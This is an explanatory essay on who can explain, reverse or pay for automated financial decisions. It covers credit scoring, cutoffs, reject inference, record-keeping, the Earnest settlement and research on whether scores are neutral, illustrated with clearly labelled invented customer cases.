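# Accountability for automated financial decisions: credit denials, repricing, account flags and collateral liquidation

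## What it means to be accountable for an automated financial decision

Banks, insurers, brokers and lending platforms use statistical models and fixed rules to decide who gets a loan, what an existing customer pays, which deposits look criminal, and when to sell the assets that secure a debt. Employees once made these decisions case by case. A decision is automated if a model or rule sets its outcome, even if a person formally approves it, as when a clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal that appears on the screen. Being accountable for such a decision means having a duty to explain and justify it to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

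Four invented cases, one for each kind of decision, illustrate the duty. In each, the customer would want to know who can explain the decision, who can reverse it, and who pays if it was wrong.

Amira applies for a £9,000 car loan and is refused within seconds. The branch adviser sees one word on the screen and cannot explain the refusal. An analyst in the credit-risk department, whom Amira will never meet, could look up what counted against her. An underwriter may have the power to reverse the refusal, if the bank still employs underwriters for loans of this size. If the refusal was a mistake, Amira is the first to pay for it, through the higher rate another lender charges her.

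Daniel has held the same credit card for nine years. Overnight the bank cuts his limit from £6,000 to £2,500 and raises his interest rate, and he finds out when a garage declines the card. He hadn't applied for anything, so he had no occasion to ask for reasons. The pricing team can explain why it tightened terms for customers who resemble him, though perhaps nobody has looked at his individual case. The call centre can log a request for a review, but Daniel has the lower limit and pays the higher rate until someone acts on it.

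Rosa's bakery deposits its takings from a street festival, and monitoring software flags the deposit as possible money laundering. The bank freezes the account the day before wages are due. An investigator could lift the freeze but doesn't speak to customers, and the staff who do may not be allowed to tell Rosa the reason. Even if the money is legitimate, she has to find another way to pay the wages.

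Kofi has borrowed $40,000 against digital tokens, under a contract that lets the platform sell them once their value drops below $50,000, or 125% of the debt. At three in the morning the price dips and a program sells all the tokens for $49,000. By breakfast they would sell for $58,000. The platform can easily explain the sale because the contract states the rule, but reversing it is nearly impossible because the tokens now belong to strangers. After repaying the loan, Kofi has $9,000 instead of the $18,000 he would have had if the program had waited. He probably has no claim to the difference unless he can show a fault in the process, such as a bad price feed.

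A useful definition of accountability has to distinguish explanation from remedy. Kofi has a full explanation and no remedy. Rosa may get a remedy without an explanation, because somebody can unfreeze the account.

### The parts of accountability

Most writers on the subject start from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In Amira's case the bank is the actor. She can question it, but she can impose little on it beyond taking her business elsewhere, so she needs a stronger forum, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Even then, one part can be missing while the others are in place. The bank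 might answer the ombudsman with a form letter instead of an explanation, or face no consequences after the ombudsman finds against it.

Bovens also asks who, within an organisation, the actor is. A forum may hold to account the organisation as a single body, the person at the top on behalf of everyone below, every member collectively, or each individual for their own contribution. The choice matters because large organisations divide a decision among many people, and an outsider may find nobody whose part was large enough to justify holding them to account. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates computers.

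*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, criticises the literature for treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. It calls transparency on its own "publication without consequence". A bank could publish the full documentation of its lending model without giving Amira access to a person who must defend the refusal. Explainability is a property of the model, or of the tools for analysing it, that lets an analyst work out which facts about an applicant affected the result. Such a tool might show that Amira's short time at her address led to the refusal, but someone must still have a duty to answer whether that is a good reason to refuse her.

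Liability is the legal obligation to bear a cost or penalty. A firm can be liable without being accountable, because it can pay to settle a claim without ever establishing why its model went wrong or changing the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof", which overstates the point, since a claimant normally has to prove at least that the harm occurred and that the defendant caused it.

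### Scores, cutoffs and decision rules

How a decision is made determines what there is to explain, and most automated financial decisions have a fairly simple structure. A score is a number that a model assigns to a person, account or transaction, usually an estimate of the chance of default or fraud. To build the model, the lender's staff collect records of past loans, including which borrowers repaid, and run a procedure that measures how strongly each recorded fact (income, missed payments, length of employment) was associated with default. The resulting formula estimates the chance of default for a new applicant. Many consumer credit scores reverse the scale, so that a high number means low risk.

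A score does nothing by itself. The lender also needs a cutoff, the score at which the outcome changes. Suppose that the bank earns £900 on a car loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,600 on one that the borrower does not. If *p* is the chance of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 900 > *p* × 6,600,

which holds when *p* is below 900 / 7,500, or 12%. A bank that cared only about average profit would set its cutoff there. If Amira's estimated chance of default is 13%, she gets a refusal; had the bank chosen 14%, perhaps because it wanted to grow, the same score would have brought her the car.

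The decision rule is the complete instruction that turns scores and other facts into an action. The bank's rule might be to refuse anyone above 12%, refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy regardless of score, and send everyone between 10% and 12% to an underwriter. Daniel's bank sets a limit and a rate for each band of scores. Rosa's bank freezes an account when a suspicion score passes a cutoff. The rule on Kofi's platform uses no score. It compares a market price with a debt and estimates nothing about Kofi.

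Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that choosing a threshold is an accountability decision and that someone should record the justification. Their threshold is the level of support from reference documents below which a checking system marks a chatbot's answer as unfounded. Raising it catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do in that setting. Much the same reasoning applies to Rosa's bank, where a lower cutoff for suspicion catches more money launderers but also freezes the accounts of more legitimate businesses, such as bakeries.

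### The responsibility gap

People chose the cutoff and wrote the rule, but nobody wrote the formula behind the score in the same sense, and philosophers see a deeper difficulty here. Andreas Matthias named it in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. An operator who misuses a factory press is responsible for the injury, and the manufacturer is responsible if the press departs from its specification. But a machine that learns acts on patterns drawn from data, and these patterns may keep changing while it is in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. On Matthias's account, nobody then has enough control to be responsible. He thought that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close this gap, and that society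 would have to live with it or give up such machines, though he did not consider giving them up realistic.

It is unclear how much of this applies to lending. Many credit models are trained once on past loans and then stay fixed until the lender replaces them, so the lender can test how a model treats any hypothetical applicant before release. But the lender may not understand why the model produces a particular result. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several representatives thought their usual approach to validation (testing by people who did not build the model) could not last in its present form. They thought the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models, and they wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes instead. That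 would help a bank catch bad results, but it might not give Amira a reason.

The argument is also incomplete, because someone who cannot predict a machine can still be responsible for switching it on, much as the owner of an unpredictable dog is responsible for letting it loose. Not knowing what a model will do in a given case may even count against the person who used it on a million cases.

In "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four gaps with different causes, and that systems that don't learn can produce them too. A culpability gap opens when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for blame. Rosa's wages go unpaid although the modeller met the accuracy target, the manager followed the approval procedure and the investigator took cases in order. A moral accountability gap opens when the people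 who carry out a decision cannot give their own reasons for it, as with the adviser facing Amira. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens or to the bodies that oversee them. It applies to a private bank only by extension, when an ombudsman or regulator asks for the explanation. The active responsibility gap is forward-looking, and opens when the people who build and run a system do not see preventing harm as their job or are not equipped to do it. The engineer who maintains Kofi's price feed may never have thought about what one bad price at three in the morning would do to a borrower.

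Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the name deflationism for the view that the whole problem is illusory, and in finance the deflationist has a good case. A bank is a legal person with a licence and money. If its model makes an unlawful decision, the bank has broken the law. UK regulators have been consistent about this. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets the position of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, as being that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or the vendors who supply them. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026 saying that the autonomy of an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation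 that deploys it. The deflationist can therefore argue that there is always someone to sue or fine, so there is no need to look for a particular employee.

The deflationist is right, at least in principle, about who pays, but a firm can be fully liable for a decision that nobody inside it can explain or put right. The FCA has found firms in roughly that state. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the examples that the FCA published on 19 October 2026 include firms that deployed AI tools before settling who governed them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. All of them were responsible under the existing rules throughout. The examples don't show how common the failure is, but even one such firm shows that a firm can be liable and still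 have a gap in accountability.

Liability also depends on the things it is supposed to replace. Amira cannot tell whether she has a claim until she knows why the bank refused her. A fine on the bank would not lift the freeze on Rosa's account by Friday. Liability can also arrive very late. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* quotes an October 2024 speech in which Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked what would follow if customers successfully challenged AI decisions after a few years, "with mass redress needed". In that scenario the firms do pay, but only after years in which no one had found or corrected the fault.

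The accountability gap that remains after this objection is narrower than the one Matthias described. It exists when a decision harms someone and no person can be made to explain it, correct it or bear consequences for it. This seems to happen more often because of how a firm has divided up its work than because the machine is hard to understand, and a firm can close a gap that it created this way.

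### How far automation has gone

The main recent evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth such survey with the FCA, published on 26 October. According to The Legal 500, 86% of the 196 firms that responded reported using AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

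The detailed findings come mostly from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% (about 84 firms) had deployed AI agents, and only 2%, probably no more than two or three firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action and leave the decision and its execution to a person. Firms were willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and customer communications. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

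Firms can automate decisions without using agents, so the 2% figure does not measure how many firms do so. None of the four customers' cases above required an agent. An ordinary credit model with a cutoff can refuse Amira, and a few lines of code can sell Kofi's tokens. The 2024 survey is more relevant because it asked about automated decision-making in general. It found that 55% of reported AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But that figure counts uses of AI, while the 2% counts firms, so comparing them cannot show a trend. And a firm's report that people make the final decision does not show how often those people depart from the recommendation, which depends on whether they have the time, information and authority to do so.

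According to Lewis Silkin, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and most had formal accountability structures, which typically made business leaders or executives responsible for AI systems and their outputs. Firms widely reported human approval and review before launch, but much less often reported continuing monitoring or periodic review afterwards. While 77% relied on deep technical understanding of systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for systems from suppliers. An executive can be formally responsible for a model that nobody at the firm is able to explain to a customer.

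The rise from 75% to 86% needs careful interpretation because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. As a hypothetical example, if 75 of 100 firms used AI in one survey and the next added 60 firms that all used it, the share would rise to 84% without any firm changing its practice. Participation was also voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), another law firm's note, published while the survey was open, and firms with an AI programme to describe may have been more willing to take part. The results therefore describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. They are also a poor guide to how many customers AI affects, since the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material.

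## Finding the human choices inside a model's output

To trace a refusal back to people, an investigator starts with the file on one application. It should contain the date, the model version, the facts about the applicant, her score, the cutoff in force that day, any fixed rule she triggered, and the name of any employee who intervened. These records show whether the lender refused her under a fixed rule before using her score, because her score fell on the wrong side of the cutoff, or because an employee overrode the model's output. A refusal by rule or by an employee is quick to trace, but tracing a refusal based on her score means examining choices that people may have made years before she applied.

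The investigator needs records because staff may not know the whole chain. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), draws on interviews about German lending. It describes a bank that sorts applications into green, red and yellow, with risk analysts deciding only the yellow ones. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority over clear cases. The researchers concluded that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the process, and that some employees did not know whether their system ran on fixed rules or on AI. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but it would explain why Amira's branch adviser has nothing to tell her.

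The clearest official account of how lenders build a score is *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. The text dates from March 2007 and covers credit cards, but most of the steps apply to any scored loan.

### What counts as default

A model that estimates the chance of default needs a definition of default, and lenders disagree about it. According to the FDIC, for customers with good credit histories, lenders normally count an account as bad if the borrower is 90 days or more behind, has a record of late payment or adverse public records, or has a debt that the lender has written off. A bank may use a different definition for scoring than it uses in its accounts. The definition also depends on the period it covers. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they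 are to fall seriously behind in the 24 months after scoring. Under a 24-month definition, a borrower who keeps up a five-year car loan for two and a half years and then stops paying counts as good.

Model developers usually propose the definition of default, and credit-risk managers approve it. The record should state the number of days overdue, the period, the alternatives they considered and the default rate each would have produced. Without this record, other departments may combine figures based on different definitions. Suppose that 120 of every 1,000 borrowers fall 90 days behind. Of these, 80 never recover and cost the lender $6,000 each, while the other 40 catch up at no cost. The expected loss is then $480 per loan. An analyst who finds a 12% default rate in one file and a $6,000 loss in another will calculate $720, and the lender will refuse people it could have lent to at a profit.

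### Which past applicants are in the data

The developers also choose the years, regions and products from which the model learns. The FDIC wants the sample to resemble the people whom the lender will score, and warns that a model built on years without a recession may predict badly in one. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, reported that examiners had found banks applying models to products, applicants and areas that the models had not been built or checked for. A record of the sample's dates, sources and exclusions lets a reviewer notice such a mismatch. Without one, the first sign may be a run of bad loans, or of refusals that nobody can justify.

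A larger gap remains even in a well-chosen sample, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a statistical paper on this problem, uses public records from LendingClub, a US online lender. The records include 390,644 usable applications from 2012. LendingClub made 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers, or about 16%, defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277 applicants, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If LendingClub had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if none had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone cannot rule them out. The loan amounts for the two groups are also not strictly comparable, because LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount on a loan it made, whereas the amount on a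 rejected application is what the person asked for.

Developers must decide whether to leave rejected applicants out of the data or guess how they would have repaid loans they never received. The industry calls this guessing reject inference. The FDIC describes a typical minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, whom the developers then divide into good and bad by assumption. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. The first scores rejected applicants with a model built on accepted ones and labels those whose predicted risk is above a threshold as defaulters, so any mistake in that model passes into the next. The second, parcelling, groups rejected applicants by score and assumes a default rate for each group. Suppose accepted borrowers in one group default 15% of the time, and the group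 has 200 rejected applicants. If an analyst assumes the rejected applicants are one and a half times as risky, 45 of them enter the data as defaulters, and if she assumes they are twice as risky, 60 do.

Better statistics can help only so much. One approach relies on a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but played no part in who got a loan once repayment and the other facts are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will already have used any such fact to choose its borrowers.

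A lender can learn more by approving some applicants at random and seeing who repays. The FDIC considered it too expensive to lend to likely defaulters to improve a model, but Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a lender of small loans. Using that sample and simulations, they found that reject inference, which means guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, had only modest potential to improve a model. Tests on accepted borrowers alone overstate how well a model works, and correcting the lender's tests was more promising. It raised profit by about 8% when they used the corrected test to choose how many applicants to accept. The validation team should therefore be able to see how many of the outcomes in the data are guesses, who chose the method and what default rate that person assumed. Otherwise the next team may mistake the guesses for real defaults.

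### Variables and fixed rules

Developers may start with hundreds of facts about each applicant and keep far fewer. According to the FDIC, common choices include past repayment, current debt, time at the present address, time with the employer and occupation. Examiners expect the lender to leave out facts that predict nothing and facts the law forbids it to use, such as race. The developers normally propose the list and the compliance department checks it. The record should show why the developers kept each variable and who approved it, and list the variables they rejected so that nobody reintroduces one by accident.

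The same record should include how the model handles missing data. If a card issuer does not report a customer's credit limit, a scoring model may substitute the highest balance she has ever had. A customer who owes $1,800 on a $5,000 limit is using 36% of it. If her highest balance was $2,000, the model would calculate 90% instead, and her score may fall. She did nothing to cause this, and nobody can trace it to the substitution unless someone documented it.

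A lender may also be unable to trace the human choices behind a finished score it bought from a supplier. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score, it cited trade secrecy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that trade secrecy does not automatically defeat such a request. A lender would still do well to agree in the contract on its access to the supplier's choices, before a customer has to go to court.

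Fixed refusal rules, like the one on recent bankruptcies at Amira's bank, are easier to understand than a model but also easier to overlook. Credit-policy managers usually write these rules, often for a reason that made sense at the time. The record should give each rule's exact condition, reason, start date and review date. Without that record, a rule can stay in force for years after its reason no longer applies, and the model's validators may never test it because it is not part of the model.

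Under US guidance, a bank could validate its credit score carefully but leave its refusal rules outside its model risk programme. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, and withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An applicant can be refused because of either the score or a rule, so it makes sense to keep the same record for both.

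### Deriving the cutoff

Senior credit managers, or a committee of them, normally choose the cutoff. The simplest defensible choice is the break-even point, which was 12% for Amira's loan. To find it for any loan, let *p* be the applicant's chance of default, *M* the lender's profit if she repays and *L* its loss if she defaults. Lending pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*M* > *pL*.

Adding *pM* to both sides gives *M* > *p*(*M* + *L*). The lender should therefore lend whenever *p* is below

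*p*\* = *M* / (*M* + *L*).

Suppose a lender makes $1,200 on a loan that the borrower repays. It expects a defaulter to owe $9,000 and expects to recover $3,000 of that, so *L* is $6,000 and the cutoff is 1,200 / 7,200, or 16.7%. If it expects to recover $4,500 instead, *L* is $4,500 and the cutoff is 1,200 / 5,700, or 21.1%. The lender would refuse an applicant with an 18% chance of default under the first assumption, because it would expect to lose $96 on her loan, and approve her under the second, because it would expect to make $174. The lender's decision changes once the assumed recovery passes about $3,530, which is 39% of the debt, compared with 33% in the first assumption.

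The applicant is identical in both cases. The decision on her application depends on an estimate of how much the lender recovers from other people's unpaid debts. She never sees that estimate, and it may come from a finance or collections department that has no other part in lending. It probably doesn't come from the model that scored her. The FDIC notes that credit scores are good at predicting the probability of default but generally not the size of the loss, for which lenders normally use other models.

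The 18% also depends partly on human choices. Most scores only rank people by risk, so staff must convert a score into a probability by checking how often people with that score have defaulted, a step called calibration. A credit bureau's chart might list a default rate of one in 20 for a given score, while five in 20 of a particular bank's customers with that score actually default. If the bank kept using the chart, it would accept people it meant to refuse.

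Few lenders follow the break-even formula exactly. It assumes that every loan has the same *M* and *L* and that the lender cares only about average profit, whereas managers also consider marketing and service costs, and may accept more defaults to grow. An investigator can still use the formula by rearranging it to *L* = *M*(1 − *p*\*) / *p*\*. A lender that makes $1,200 on a good loan and refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10% is behaving as if each default cost it $10,800. If its own records put the loss at $6,000, somebody should be able to explain the difference. The lender may be cautious about a recession or short of money to lend, or nobody may have revisited the cutoff since recoveries improved. To tell these apart, the investigator needs a record of *M*, *L*, their sources and the date the lender chose the cutoff.

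### Who may override

Some employees can override the model's result by approving an applicant it would reject or rejecting one it would approve. Credit-policy managers usually decide who has this power. The FDIC wants lenders to use it with considerable caution, because a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff at all. The FDIC's concern is the bank's losses, but for a borrower with unusual circumstances, an override may be the only way to get a loan.

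The lender should record who made each override, in which direction and why, along with the later repayment history if it made the loan. Otherwise two similar applicants can receive different decisions and nobody can show why. Overrides also affect later models. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff reject applicants who have a court judgment for debt, although the score would accept them. If the model's variables don't include court judgments, the next model is trained on a group that staff selected using information missing from its data.

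### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows how several of these choices can go unrecorded at one lender. On 10 July 2025, the state's Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, mainly a student-loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details below come from the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation. They are allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and no court tested them at trial.

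The main dispute about variables concerned the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. Until September 2017, Earnest used it in scoring applicants for student loan refinancing. Two applicants with the same income and repayment history could therefore receive different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans. The Attorney General alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms, and so had a disparate impact (a disadvantage to a protected group, without sufficient justification, from a rule that is neutral on its face). People at Earnest had chosen the variables and weights in this early model because they expected these to predict default.

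Until June 2023, Earnest used a fixed rule to refuse any applicant without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. It applied the rule before applicants had submitted a full application and before it assessed their ability to repay. The Attorney General alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Examining the scoring model would not have revealed the problem, because the rule excluded these applicants before the model scored them.

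The allegations about overrides are the most revealing about record-keeping. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018, with no written policy on how to decide and no practice of recording their decisions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes. The office also alleged that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate these earlier decisions, which would have built unexplained choices into the model.

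The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models, or some of their inputs, for disparate impact, or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. A company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate. Adverse action notices tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, but staff chose those reasons from a menu that at times left out educational variables the models used.

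Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, the green-card rule and a ranking of schools. It must appoint an oversight team with a named chair, test its models and fixed rules every year, and keep an inventory of both. For each model, the inventory covers the training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each rule, it covers the facts considered, the thresholds and the period of use. One employee must be responsible for this work. Earnest must also keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction and the outcome. After an initial review and report, it must send the Attorney General annual reports for three years.

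These terms specify the records that a trace needs well, and they give fixed rules as much weight as models. But Earnest must keep documentation of each lending decision for only four years, which looks short. If that limit had applied earlier, the company could have discarded the file on a September 2017 refusal as early as September 2021, almost four years before the settlement.

### A one-page decision record

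A bank can keep most of this on one page for each model, supported by longer documents. The FDIC already expects model documentation to name the key personnel, give the main dates and explain why the procedures were chosen. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes it as sound practice to document key modelling choices and name the individuals responsible for key activities. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it.

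The owner of each choice should be a person who can explain it, even if a committee approved it, but need not be the senior manager accountable for the whole area. The reason should be specific enough to turn out wrong, since a reviewer can't check "business judgement". The date should be the day of the decision, because a reason given after a complaint is much weaker evidence of why the bank acted.

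The record below is for an invented lender that uses the first of the two cutoffs above. The applicant at 18% can use it to find Dana Whitlock, who set the loss at $6,000 based on recoveries in 2023 and 2024. If the lender has since begun to recover $4,500 from each defaulter, the applicant has a reason to ask for the cutoff to change, and Whitlock must answer her.

**Personal loans, model version 4, in use from 2 March 2026**

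| Choice | Decision | Owner | Reason | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90 days behind within 24 months | Ruth Keller, model owner | A 12-month period missed a third of defaults | 12 May 2025 |
| Past applicants | Loans made from 2018 to 2022 | Ruth Keller | Includes the 2020 downturn; all loans have 24 months of history | 12 May 2025 |
| Rejected applicants | Assumed 1.5 times as likely to default as accepted borrowers with similar scores | Ian Brandt, lead developer | An estimate; 400 randomly approved loans will test it in 2027 | 2 June 2025 |
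| Variables | 14 allowed; college attended excluded | Carla Moretti, compliance | Each improves prediction; college may disadvantage protected groups | 7 July 2025 |
| Fixed rules | Refuse after a bankruptcy in the past 12 months | Tom Hale, credit policy | 31% of such borrowers defaulted; review in March 2027 | 8 September 2025 |
| Profit and loss | *M* = $1,200; *L* = $6,000 | Dana Whitlock, finance | Average recovery of $3,000 on $9,000 owed, 2023–2024 | 3 November 2025 |
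| Cutoff | Refuse at 16.7% or above | Peter Lindqvist, credit director | Break-even; no allowance for growth | 1 December 2025 |
| Overrides | Senior underwriters only, in either direction, with a written reason | Tom Hale | Income that the application form does not capture | 1 December 2025 |

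## Testing the claim that a score is neutral

A lender can admit that its staff chose the data, the variables and the cutoff, and still argue that the score is neutral because the same formula applies to every applicant and involves no personal opinion of them. Amira's branch adviser might sincerely tell her this. The claim is partly true, and a lender can check much of the rest against its own records, but people tend to accept or reject the claim before anyone has tested it.

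### Why a number looks impartial

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that officials often turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. When electricity companies, railways and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps answered with increasingly uniform cost-benefit calculations, so that each decision seemed to follow from a method rather than anybody's preference. French state engineers made similar calculations, but their standing was secure and they kept more discretion. In Porter's account, strict rules appeal most to officials with powerful critics and little authority of their own.

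A loan officer is in a similar position. If he refuses Amira on his own judgement, he has to defend his opinion of her, but if he points to a score, he only has to show that he read it correctly. Lenders might therefore want scores for protection even if scores predicted no better than loan officers do. That possibility is a reason to ask for evidence that scores are accurate, though scores adopted for self-protection can still be accurate.

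Experiments on how people respond to algorithms have had mixed results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked 202 people online to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Participants could revise their guess after seeing a second estimate, which was the same for everyone, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. On average, those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and the others moved 30%. In a later experiment, national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

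Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had found the opposite reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, about 360 participants used application files to predict how well business students had done, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. Among those who had seen its practice forecasts, including some mistakes, only about a quarter chose it, although it was more accurate than they were.

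A later meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), suggests that both reactions are real. It pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for individual treatment, and otherwise preferred a human. A loan applicant may accept that a score predicts default better than a bank clerk and still want someone to consider her circumstances. According to Consumer Reports findings relayed by Ballard Spahr, a US law firm, about 75% of consumers worry about bias or unfair treatment from AI in finance, while 8% think current laws protect them adequately.

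Apparent neutrality may matter more after something has gone wrong. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants, including a sample of technology workers, read about a company whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the choices than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The main reason was that they saw less prejudice behind the decision. The scenarios concerned hiring and had no real victims, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown. If it carries over, a bank that replaces loan officers with a model would face weaker complaints about the same refusals.

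People may also behave differently when they delegate a task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*. In the main task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, and 12–16% when they only set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The vaguer instruction let people profit from a lie without having to state it. Similarly, a credit manager can ask for the most profitable model without having to say whom it should refuse. But wanting a profitable loan book is not dishonest, and a die-roll game is weak evidence about credit departments.

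### The neutrality argument, premise by premise

The argument for neutrality has three premises: the same rule applies to everyone, it predicts accurately, and it has no intent to discriminate. The conclusion is that the rule's results are fair.

A fixed model produces the same result from the same facts, which is an advantage over unrecorded overrides like those alleged at Earnest. But a uniform rule can still depend on facts that differ between groups because of how those groups were treated in the past. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the leading American example, a power company required a high-school diploma from everyone seeking its better jobs. At the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company could not show that the diploma was related to the work. The US Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful.

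Credit scores are easier to defend than the diploma because they do predict default. In a 2007 report to Congress, Federal Reserve economists tested scores on the credit records of about 300,000 people. They found that the scores ranked people by risk within each major racial group. Black borrowers on average defaulted somewhat more often than other people with the same score, so the scores did not, on average, exaggerate their risk.

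A score can be right on average for a group and still distinguish poorly between the individuals in it. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 200 people who will default, and that the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 16.7%. People in the first group have long credit records, and the score puts 700 of them at 5% and 300 at 55%, which correctly implies 200 defaults (35 + 165). People in the second group have such short records that the score puts all of them at 20%, which also implies 200 defaults. The lender approves 700 people in the first group and nobody in the second, although 800 of them would have repaid. If both groups' average risk had been 15%, the lender would have approved everyone in the second group. A lack of information therefore harms a group when its average risk is above the cutoff.

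In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found this pattern in US data. Widely used credit scores were noisier indicators of default for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contained less information. Model design contributed much less. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approval rates. If they are right, a lender would gain more from collecting better data, such as records of rent payments, than from adjusting its formula.

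A scoring formula has no intent to discriminate by race, so replacing a prejudiced loan officer with one should remove at least that officer's prejudice. But the people who build the formula have aims, and the pursuit of profit can produce a racial gap that nobody wanted.

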